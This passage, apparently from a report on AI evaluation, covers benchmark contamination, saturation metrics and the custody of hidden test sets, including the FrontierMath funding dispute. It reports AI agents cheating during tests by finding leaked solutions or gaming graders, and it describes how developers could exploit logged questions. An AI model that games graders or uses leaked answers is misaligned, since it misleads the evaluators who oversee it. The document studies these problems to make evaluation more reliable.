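SWE-Bench Pro also turned out to contain broken tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

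If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass. The model could have passed others through lucky guesses or remembered answers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Answers found during the test

Contamination during a test leaves better evidence, because the tester can keep a transcript of what the model did. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports on a search of past transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues make the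 same distinction, because isolating the model helps with the first problem and better scoring helps with the second.

Models found the solution and used it to succeed in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. They succeeded by gaming the grader in at least another 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on one of CAISI's internal hacking benchmarks. The rates for solution contamination are far smaller than the gains of dozens of points that deliberate training on test questions can bring. But Hamin and Edelman give them as lower bounds, and an average over many runs could hide one model that cheats much more than the rest.

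Anthropic found a similar problem in its own results on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can track down obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 it added a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detection system had found 11 answers that a team of agents had reached by unintended routes, all missed by the first system. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also lowered the equivalent score for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

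The corrections are small because a strong model can often find the answer legitimately too. Contamination is also easier to fix when it is caught during the test. Anthropic could block the leak and repeat the questions, whereas a developer that discovers test questions in its training data may have to retrain the model. But the monitoring depended on Anthropic, which ran the test, held the transcripts and had to publish a lower score for its own product.

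### What developers disclose

If outsiders can't detect contamination reliably, they have to depend on what developers and testers tell them. Angulo and colleagues measured how much these groups disclose. They selected 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), 20 papers on benchmarks and nine reports by outside testers. Two coders who had not helped design the study read the documents independently. For the first capability score in each document, they recorded whether the text fully stated, partly mentioned or omitted each of eight kinds of information, including the checks for each of the five routes of contamination. The rates below cover 38 documents because three were excluded.

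| Route | Fully stated | At least mentioned | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | Often only the developer |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | Often only the developer |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | Often only the developer |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | Whoever runs the test |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | Whoever runs the test |

None of the documents addressed all five routes, but that standard is a little harsh, because the acquired route could apply to only 21 of them, and the 5% in that row is one document. A long system card might also describe its checks for a later score. But most documents didn't mention even the oldest and best-known risk, that the test questions were in the training data. Benchmark papers disclosed the most on seven of the eight items and system cards generally the least, perhaps because a system card has to cover dozens of tests.

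The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder later repeated five documents, agreement with their own earlier judgments was 0.84.

The zeros look worse than they are, because two coders who each mark an item as absent in 89% of documents will agree about 80% of the time even if they choose the documents at random. On derivative contamination, these two agreed 79% of the time. The disagreement over acquired contamination is more serious, because in 10 of the 18 disputed cases the coders differed on whether the model had any way to look up answers. A rule requiring developers to report contamination would need clearer definitions before anyone could enforce it fairly.

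Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that lets respondents answer "unknown" if they give a reason. The reason can be that nobody could have checked, that somebody could have but didn't, or that the developer knows but won't say ("withheld"). This protects university testers who cannot see a company's training data, while "withheld" puts the company's secrecy on record. But the form relies on self-reporting, and outsiders can't verify the answers.

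### The cost of monitoring

Careful audits take a lot of skilled labour. Engineers carried out about 5,100 reviews for the original selection of SWE-bench Verified, at least 830 for the audit of 138 tasks, and another 1,430 for the audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A large company can pay for this work, but the academics and small organisations that make many benchmarks often can't.

AI models are reducing the labor that some of this work requires. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, so CAISI had language models score them against a list of known kinds of cheating. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents flagged fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did, but they flagged none that most engineers considered sound.

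Anyone can search the training data of an open model such as OLMo 2. For a closed model, only the developer, or somebody it lets in, can check directly whether the training data included the test questions, and cheaper labour doesn't change that. Whoever runs a test can keep the transcripts and try altered questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

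Developers can still watch one another to some extent, as OpenAI did when it questioned its rivals' models. This is close to Ostrom's idea of users as monitors. But unreliable detectors limit what anyone can do with a suspicion. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have trained on a test, and that a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 12 models that trained on the test and eight that didn't, so two in five accusations are false. Removing a model from a leaderboard on that evidence alone would be unfair. A public request for an explanation does much less harm to an innocent developer, which is a practical argument for Ostrom's light first penalties.

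## Comparisons of public, hidden and regularly replaced tests

Because audits often miss contamination, many benchmark makers try to prevent it by hiding their questions or replacing them before they leak. If this works, protected benchmarks should stay useful for longer than public ones. The broadest comparison of benchmarks so far only partly tests this, because it measures saturation rather than score inflation.

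### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text-only benchmarks. They took most of them from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, keeping those that at least five reports used. They added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

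For each benchmark they calculated a saturation index from the scores of the five best models. An index near 1 means that the five are too close to tell apart, and an index near 0 means that they are well separated. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The index works out as follows:

1. Take the square root of the number of questions. The calculation treats the 500 problems as if there were only 22.4.
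2. Work out the standard error of the gap between the two models: √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018)/22.4) = 0.0338, or 3.38 points.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: 1.0/3.38 = 0.296.
4. Square the result and take the negative exponential: exp(−0.296²) = 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark's saturation high if its index is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

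That count depends heavily on the first step. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions so that the largest benchmarks would not automatically look unsaturated. There is a case for this, since leaderboards often mix scores from different prompts and scoring methods, and extra questions don't average out those errors. But it makes the standard errors several times larger than usual. The table compares their figures with the gap measured in ordinary standard errors, which use the full number of questions. If five models were equally good and their errors independent, the ordinary figure would exceed 2.7 by chance only about 5% of the time.

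| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Gap in the study's standard errors | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 4.2 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 8.7 | 0.22 |

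LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated in this study, though by ordinary standards it could still separate the first-ranked model from the fifth. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their calculation with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore a fairly good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but using ordinary standard errors could only lower the figure of 29.

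The index can also be high when models are well below full marks, as on LiveBench, where the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation, because nobody knows the highest score a benchmark allows. Mistakes in the answer key can put that limit below 100%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes such faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from published research. One question had three valid answers. For another, the only answer marked correct was the abbreviation of a university's name, so a model that gave the full name was marked wrong.

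### Age, size and mastery

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. Akhtar and colleagues call this difference modest and not statistically significant. In their statistical model, which considered many properties at once, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller tests more saturated. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free answers. Tests in several languages looked more durable at first, mainly because they were newer.

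The effect of test size is partly built into the index. With the same scores, a MATH-500 four times as long would have an index of 0.84 instead of 0.92, because a given gap between models is more reliable when measured on more questions. Making tests longer is still useful because it can help separate closer models, but this effect is unrelated to how developers treat the test.

The effect of a test's age is harder to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues attribute it to exposure, meaning that developers optimise against an old test for longer and more of it reaches their training data. But older tests were also written for weaker models. The best model in the original MATH paper of 2021 scored 6.9%. Five years later, leading models could solve about 70% of AIME problems even in rewritten form, so much of the rise on MATH must be real progress. A test scores as saturated on the index whether models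 have mastered it or memorised it.

If overuse were the main cause of saturation, the most popular benchmarks should have saturated faster than others of the same age. However, citation counts and other signs of popularity explained little additional variation in saturation once the statistical model included age. This counts somewhat against the commons theory, though citations are a poor measure of how often developers tune to a test. The selection also left out most benchmarks with few users, so the sample contains hardly any old, little-used tests, which would be the best cases for separating the effects of overuse from real improvement in models.

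### Four hidden tests

Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable difference in saturation between public and hidden benchmarks. The two groups were of similar age, so age does not explain the result. In its conference slides, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, lists private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were hidden, which is too few to show reliably whether hiding helps. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a simple count could not have met the usual 5% standard of evidence in favour of hiding. Comparing the index values themselves could do a little better, but with four cases it would still miss anything short of a large effect.

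The index is also a poor way to judge secrecy, because cheating can lower it. Suppose five models can each answer 80% of a 500-question test. The gap between their scores is zero and the index is 1, its maximum. If one developer trains its model on the whole test and the model scores 100%, the gap widens to 20 points and the index falls to 0.004. By this measure the test is now almost completely unsaturated, even though its ranking has become worthless. A hidden test that prevented such cheating would look more saturated than a public test that allowed it.

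Makers of a new benchmark could test the effect of secrecy much better by splitting the questions at random, as Kaggle does, and publishing only one half. If models released over the next few years did better on the public half, leaks or tuning would be the likely cause. Training on the public half could also raise scores on the hidden half, as happened when Olmo 3 was trained on half of MuSR, and the comparison would miss that shared gain.

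Scoring only the hidden part of a test also makes the scores noisier. If a custodian counts only a hidden fraction *h* of the questions, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√*h*, or about 2.4 when *h* is one sixth. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes this added noise in a simulation of 13 benchmarks, where it slows developers' learning. The simulation leaves out anything developers could learn from the public questions.

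### Fresh questions

A benchmark that regularly replaces its questions doesn't have to keep them secret for long. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is one such benchmark, with 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Most of the material comes from recent sources. In one task, a program inserts misspellings into the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. In another, the model puts the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot back in order. The mathematics questions include problems from the past year's school competitions, with the wording and the order of the answers changed. Every question has a definite answer, so a program can score the responses.

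The plan was to replace a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and the easiest tasks, and to publish each new batch a month after first using it. That pace would replace the whole test in about six months. A model whose training data ended four months before the test could have trained on roughly a sixth of the published questions. It could have trained on more of the underlying material, because a competition problem may be nearly a year old when it enters the test.

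In practice, the replacement was slower. The paper includes models from November 2024 but reports only two updates since LiveBench's release in June. The first added 90 questions, for a total of 1,000, and removed none, while the second replaced 132.

White and colleagues report a correlation above 0.997 between the rankings before and after each update. At least 87% of the questions were the same each time, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. This could be because models had become familiar with the old questions, but the makers also deliberately replaced easy tasks, which should have lowered scores anyway.

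LiveBench also shows that new questions are not enough to keep a test informative. Its top five models were 1.1 points apart. By the standard sample-size calculation, separating them would have required about 11,000 questions, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same ones. Harder questions might have separated them with far fewer. Replacing leaked questions with equally difficult ones makes scores more believable but does not reduce saturation.

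LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can count only those published after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the latest release in July 2026 contained 1,055 problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025. That is an average of 44 a month, or about 530 a year. If a model solves half of a year's problems, its score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With only three months of problems, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, so a stricter date rule makes the score less precise.

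By July 2026 the newest problem in that release was more than a year old, so it had no clean problems left for models whose training data ran past April 2025. The design still worked, but nobody had kept adding new problems, which in Ostrom's terms is a failure of provision.

MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, which avoids the cost of writing new questions. But the number and length of the contests limit how many questions it has. On an AIME set of 30 problems, a score of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, so a single contest can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

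### Before and after the cutoff

Questions with known publication dates also provide a test for contamination. White and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which scores on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell sharply for problems published after a model's training cutoff. Among the problems from before the cutoff, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. Truong and colleagues mention a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the old Codeforces problems but none of the ten recent ones.

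If the two sets of ten were equally hard, a split this clean would happen by chance about once in 185,000 tries, but the newer problems may have been harder. The link with GitHub is better evidence because it comes from comparing old problems with one another, although people may share easy problems more often.

Comparing two models with different training cutoffs removes most of this difficulty. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in July. If autumn problems are harder than spring ones, both models should score lower on the autumn problems. If the models have memorized old problems, the first model's scores should already drop on the spring problems, and the second's only on the autumn ones. The comparison still assumes that developers report cutoffs accurately and don't add newer text in later stages of training. The models must also have no web access during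 the test, because solutions appear online within hours of a contest.

### Old patterns in new questions

Angulo and colleagues use the term "distributional contamination" for new questions that follow a familiar pattern. LiveBench's spelling task uses a fresh summary each time, but a developer can insert errors into a hundred thousand other summaries and train a model on those. LiveBench also generates logic puzzles with a program, so practice puzzles take little effort to produce.

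Such practice helps more on some tasks than on others. Training Olmo 3 on half of MuSR's reasoning puzzles improved its results on the other half much more than the same training did for ZebraLogic's logic grids, which resemble some of LiveBench's puzzles. Replacing questions every month would make little difference for a model trained this way. LiveBench would need new kinds of task, which take more work to invent than new examples of an old kind. White and colleagues do plan to add tasks, and their first update included 50 handwritten questions on spatial reasoning.

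Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that a model should face problems unlike anything in its training data, and that competitions can supply a steady stream of them. They would replace fixed benchmarks with repeatable procedures for producing new tests. They worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they have more than a decade of experience with how tests go wrong.

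### What replacement costs

Each GSM1k problem cost about $150. At that price, replacing a sixth of a 1,000-question benchmark every month would cost about $300,000 a year, and expert questions would cost more. LiveBench avoids most of this expense by generating some questions with programs and taking others from public sources. It also limits its leaderboard to 50 models, so a monthly update of 200 questions requires at most 10,000 answers. Its makers say their institutions can easily afford this and that volunteers help.

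New questions also bring new mistakes that nobody has had time to find. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest in which entrants had to detect artificial signals that the organisers had added to radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their answers, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had lower numerical precision than the real background, which was enough to identify them. In another contest, on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Each new batch of questions in a rotating test lacks the years of scrutiny that an old public test has usually had.

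Some saturated questions may still be useful without being replaced. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes questions that the strongest models all answer correctly and has an AI judge compare the models' written work in pairs. These comparisons helped predict how capable a model was, though they helped less when the study kept only questions that every model answered correctly. The method could delay the need for harder questions, but it depends on the judge and would not remove the effect of leaked answers.

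### Comparing scores from different rounds

Replacing questions also makes it harder to measure progress. If one model scored 70% in January and another scored 72% in July on different questions, the second might be better or its questions might be easier. *LiveBench*, a short guide to the benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that each release fixes its set of tasks, so scores within one release are comparable. LiveBench can also run its current models on each new batch of questions, but comparing them with models that have dropped off the leaderboard remains difficult.

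Testing a few models on both rounds links the two sets of scores. Suppose these models average 70% on the old questions and 64% on the new ones. In the skill model used earlier for ImageNet, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(0.64) is 0.36, so the new questions are harder by 0.17 (calculated from the unrounded values). If a new model scores 75% on the new questions, adding 0.17 to Φ⁻¹(0.75) gives 0.84, which is equivalent to 80% on the old questions.

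If the linking models are contaminated, this link can inflate the score of a model that is not. Suppose leaks had raised the linking models' old scores from 66% to 70%. The new questions would then really be harder by only 0.05, and the new model's score on the old scale should be 77%. The calculation counts the linking models' lost advantage from leaks as extra difficulty, which makes the new model's score three points too high. Errors also build up over many rounds. If each link has an independent error of one point, a chain of 12 monthly links has an error of about 3.5 points.

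Linking different benchmarks is harder still, because few models have been tested on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores existed. MMLU had scores for 77% of the models and SWE-bench Verified for 21%. As new tests replace saturated ones, a long-run trend depends on the few models that were tested on both.

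Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single capability scale to estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. If contamination had inflated the scores that link the benchmarks, it would affect estimates like this one as well as leaderboard rankings.

### Question banks in examinations

Examination boards have the same problem with human candidates. They want to reuse good questions because writing and checking new ones is expensive, but every candidate who sees a question might pass it on. They limit this exposure by drawing each exam from a much larger bank of questions. If each candidate answers 50 questions drawn at random from a bank of 1,000, about 5% of candidates see any given question. The average exposure is the length of the exam divided by the size of the bank, so halving it without shortening the exam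 requires a bank twice as large.

Many computerised exams choose each question to suit the candidate's earlier answers. Without a limit, the computer would pick the most informative questions far too often. A standard remedy, which the US Navy researchers Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, is to randomly skip overused questions some of the time. If the computer would pick a question for 40% of candidates and the limit is 10%, it asks that question in only a quarter of those cases and moves on to another in the rest.

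The American SAT, a university entrance exam, also relies on supervised rooms and rules against disclosure, and specialists monitor how its questions perform. Truong and colleagues think AI tests need stricter secrecy. People forget most of what they read in an exam, but every question sent to a commercial model passes through the developer's servers, where the company can keep it.

Model developers who keep logs can collect the questions in a test bank much faster than human candidates can. Suppose 20 candidates each take a 50-question exam drawn from a bank of 1,000, and each remembers and shares five questions. About 95 questions will have leaked, and the next candidate can expect to see about five of them. If one developer runs its model 20 times, with a new draw of 50 questions each time, its logs will contain about 640 of the 1,000. An exam board can also rest a question until candidates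 have forgotten it, but this doesn't work with a developer that has logged the question.

A custodian could instead give each developer its own fixed set of 50 questions for every run. The other 950 would stay hidden from that developer, but it could use its repeated scores to tune its model to those 50. Comparisons between developers would also be noisier, because their models would answer different questions. If two models' errors on the same questions have a correlation of 0.75, switching to separate questions means each model must answer four times as many for the comparison to be equally precise.

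Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked the moment anyone sends it to a model over a network. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, was similarly strict. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run its private questions on that model because Anthropic's rules would have required the questions to be retained. If custodians could use a question only once, a single run of a 1,000-question test would use up $150,000 worth of questions even at GSM1k's price. Most custodians can't afford that, so they have to reuse questions and trust developers not to train on the ones sent to their servers.

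## Case studies of hidden test sets and their custodians

Readers of hidden-test scores can't see the questions, so they also have to trust that the custodian's answer key is right and that no developer saw the test early. Six custodians have handled this problem quite differently.

For more than two decades, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on photographs that it doesn't release. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict the shapes of proteins before anyone publishes those shapes. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, ranks language models on unpublished questions in its SEAL leaderboards. The ARC Prize sets visual puzzles that are fairly easy for people but have been hard for AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collects expert questions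 from many disciplines. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Test | Who owns the questions | Who pays | Who may take the test, and how often | What the custodian publishes | Who checks the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face tests | The US government | Taxpayers | Any developer, at limited intervals | Detailed reports on each program's errors | Researchers, and agencies that rely on the reports |
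| CASP | The laboratories that worked out the structures | Mostly US research grants | Any group, every two years | Predictions, structures and scores, after each round | Independent assessors, and later anyone |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Scale AI | Models that Scale AI selects, unless they may have seen the questions | Scores and general methods | Nobody regularly, though Scale AI plans outside review |
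| ARC Prize | The ARC Prize Foundation | Donors | Anyone in the contest, and commercial models that the foundation selects | Scores, practice puzzles and winners' code | Anyone can inspect the winning code, but not the hidden puzzles |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its makers hold the hidden questions | Its makers | Anyone on the public questions, as often as they like | 2,500 questions with answers | Anyone, for the public questions only |
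| FrontierMath | OpenAI owns the 300 it first commissioned | Mainly OpenAI | Models that Epoch AI can run itself, while OpenAI can run most questions at will | Scores, methods and 12 sample problems | Contributors and critics, informally |

NIST has the simplest protection. Developers send it their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, so the test photographs never leave NIST. Truong and colleagues attribute NIST's good reputation partly to having no commercial stake in the results. Its reports also examine errors and demographic bias, which gives readers more to judge than a ranking.

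CASP needs secrecy for only a few months. Laboratories hold back a structure while contestants predict it, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. Everything then becomes public, so anyone who recalculated a score would soon expose a custodian who had misreported it. In 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than expected, the assessor Andrei Lupas tested it on a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years. AlphaFold's prediction helped the laboratory solve the structure, and a leak could not explain that success because nobody had the answer.

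Scale AI has a conflict of interest that NIST and CASP do not. Truong and colleagues point out that the training data Scale sells may resemble its tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no question leaks. Meta, whose own models compete on such leaderboards, also bought 49% of the company in June 2025. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a company that provides AI training data owns the private questions of a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages.

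Humanity's Last Exam has a hidden set as a check on its public one, which protects readers only if the makers report both scores.

The ARC Prize divides its hidden puzzles by how well it can protect them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2, one version of its test, has 120 "semi-private" and 120 private puzzles. The foundation sends the semi-private puzzles to commercial models over the internet and uses them for running scores during its contest. The private puzzles decide the winner. Contest entries run without internet access, which, as ARC Prize notes, rules out systems such as GPT and Claude that work only through their owners' servers. The foundation therefore never tests the leading commercial models on its best-protected puzzles. Contestants must publish their code before they learn their private score, so they can't see the result before deciding whether to disclose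 their method.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems had signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. A contractor later wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors had expected the questions to stay with Epoch AI.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, when the previous best was 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper that day acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time, but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the questions and solutions.

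The contractor's post made the arrangement widely known in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in reply. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the questions. When Fortune (2025) covered the dispute, OpenAI had not yet answered a question about how it had used its access. An OpenAI researcher later denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

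Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Without naming it, Epoch AI could have told all the contributors that an AI company was paying for their work, but it told only some of them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

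Epoch AI said it was finishing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu had first described such a held-out set as if it already existed, while Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said it was still in development and OpenAI would not see its problems beforehand.

The economist Paul Romer responded to this change in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He called the held-out set an illusion, arguing that OpenAI could read the questions and pay mathematicians to solve them. Glazer had argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its scores, but Romer replied that in a winner-takes-all market, a lie has to work only until the company has an unbeatable lead.

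Withholding the solutions prevents accidental training on the answers, though Romer is right that it would not stop a determined cheat. A company that hired mathematicians to get around it would have to trust all of them to keep quiet. Romer also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that Epoch AI's own test of the released model gave a score of about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's claim. Epoch AI published that result about its main funder's product, which is some evidence of its independence.

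Epoch AI's lower score for o3 doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier score was dishonest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference, including more computing power and better supporting software in OpenAI's test, and a different set of questions. OpenAI may have used an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released o3 may also have differed from the model OpenAI tested in December.

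The verbal promise's limited scope matters more than its lack of a signature. It covered training, but OpenAI could still have scored trial versions of a model on the questions and kept whichever did best. At a true success rate of 25% on 180 problems, the standard error is 3.2 points, so picking the best of 20 equally good versions would raise the score by up to about six points. That is far too little to explain a rise from 2% to 25%, but it could easily change the order of two close rivals. Other developers could not have done the same because they had no such access.

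A written promise from OpenAI would have helped a little. When one contributor asked how anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it, another commenter answered that a signed agreement would at least make a breach legally riskier if a whistleblower came forward.

### What the held-out problems show

FrontierMath now has two kinds of held-out problem. In Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, OpenAI has all 290 private questions but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, a smaller and harder set, OpenAI had no copy of 20 of the 48 private problems when Epoch AI ran the tests below. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

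| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI concluded from the first row that there was no evidence of overfitting, and that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. Both conclusions are fair, but these tests would miss many real differences. In the last row, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so even a real advantage of that size would usually go undetected.

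If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier for it, and an easier held-out set can hide an advantage on the other problems. Testing a rival's models on both groups would help show how much the problems differ in difficulty, because the rival has had no access to either group. OpenAI's gap could then be compared with the rival's.

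Keeping a problem secret also doesn't hide published research that could help solve it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### What the model's owner can see

A custodian that tests a closed model has to send every question to the developer's servers. Encrypting the connection protects the question from eavesdroppers, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, and the developer can then store it.

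A developer that receives only the questions may be able to work out the answers itself. ARC's puzzles are easy enough for people that one employee could probably solve all 120 semi-private ones in a few days. For harder questions, a developer could run its best model many times and keep the most common answer, or pay experts to solve them. According to a commenter on the contractor's post, Epoch AI's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per FrontierMath problem. At the top rate, 50 solutions would cost $50,000, which is very little for a large AI company.

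There is no public evidence that a developer has collected test questions from its logs in this way. Doing it deliberately would be risky, since employees might object or talk to the press. It could also happen by accident if a company trains on user conversations without filtering out those from testers.

FrontierMath's held-out problems have also reached a model developer's servers. When technical faults interrupted its automated test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's servers had therefore received the text of all 20 held-out problems before Epoch AI used them to test GPT-5.4 Pro. This doesn't mean that anybody at OpenAI kept or used them, but "held out" now means only that the problems are outside the set OpenAI has agreed to hold.

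### Agreements, sealed computers and unreadable questions

The easiest protection to arrange is an agreement that the developer will delete the questions. ARC Prize requires this kind of zero-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests, but still acknowledges a risk of leaks. Outsiders can't see whether a company has deleted its logs. Companies may also have good reasons to keep them, such as detecting misuse, and a custodian that insists on deletion can't test those companies' models.

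Custodians can avoid the developer's servers if the model's parameters are public. For data security, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, Fireworks. The model did as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems instead of 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

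When a closed model is tested on hidden questions, the custodian doesn't want to reveal the questions and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model's parameters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how this makes many developers reluctant to grant outside testers deep access. One answer is a sealed computing environment where the developer loads an encrypted model and the custodian loads encrypted questions. Special hardware decrypts both without letting either side read the other's material, and releases only the results.

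Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, discuss a system of this kind called TRUCE, which also lets a trusted owner of the questions run the model. They object that private testing limits how often people can run a test, and that its cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage. Both sides also have to trust the hardware and whoever set it up. The developer still receives a score, so a sealed computer does not reduce adaptive overfitting.

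Al-Lawati and colleagues would rather publish benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Their May 2026 proposal uses a difference between how language models train and how they answer. A model can train on a question only if it has the text. When it answers a question, it first turns the question into lists of numbers, called keys and values, and then works from those. The proposal has four steps:

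1. The benchmark's makers feed each question to a widely used open model, the "anchor".
2. They publish the keys and values, the anchor's internal state at the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. They keep the question itself.
3. A tester converts the numbers into the form that another model uses, with a mapping calculated from the two models' parameters or from other texts that both have processed.
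4. The second model continues from the converted numbers and writes an answer.

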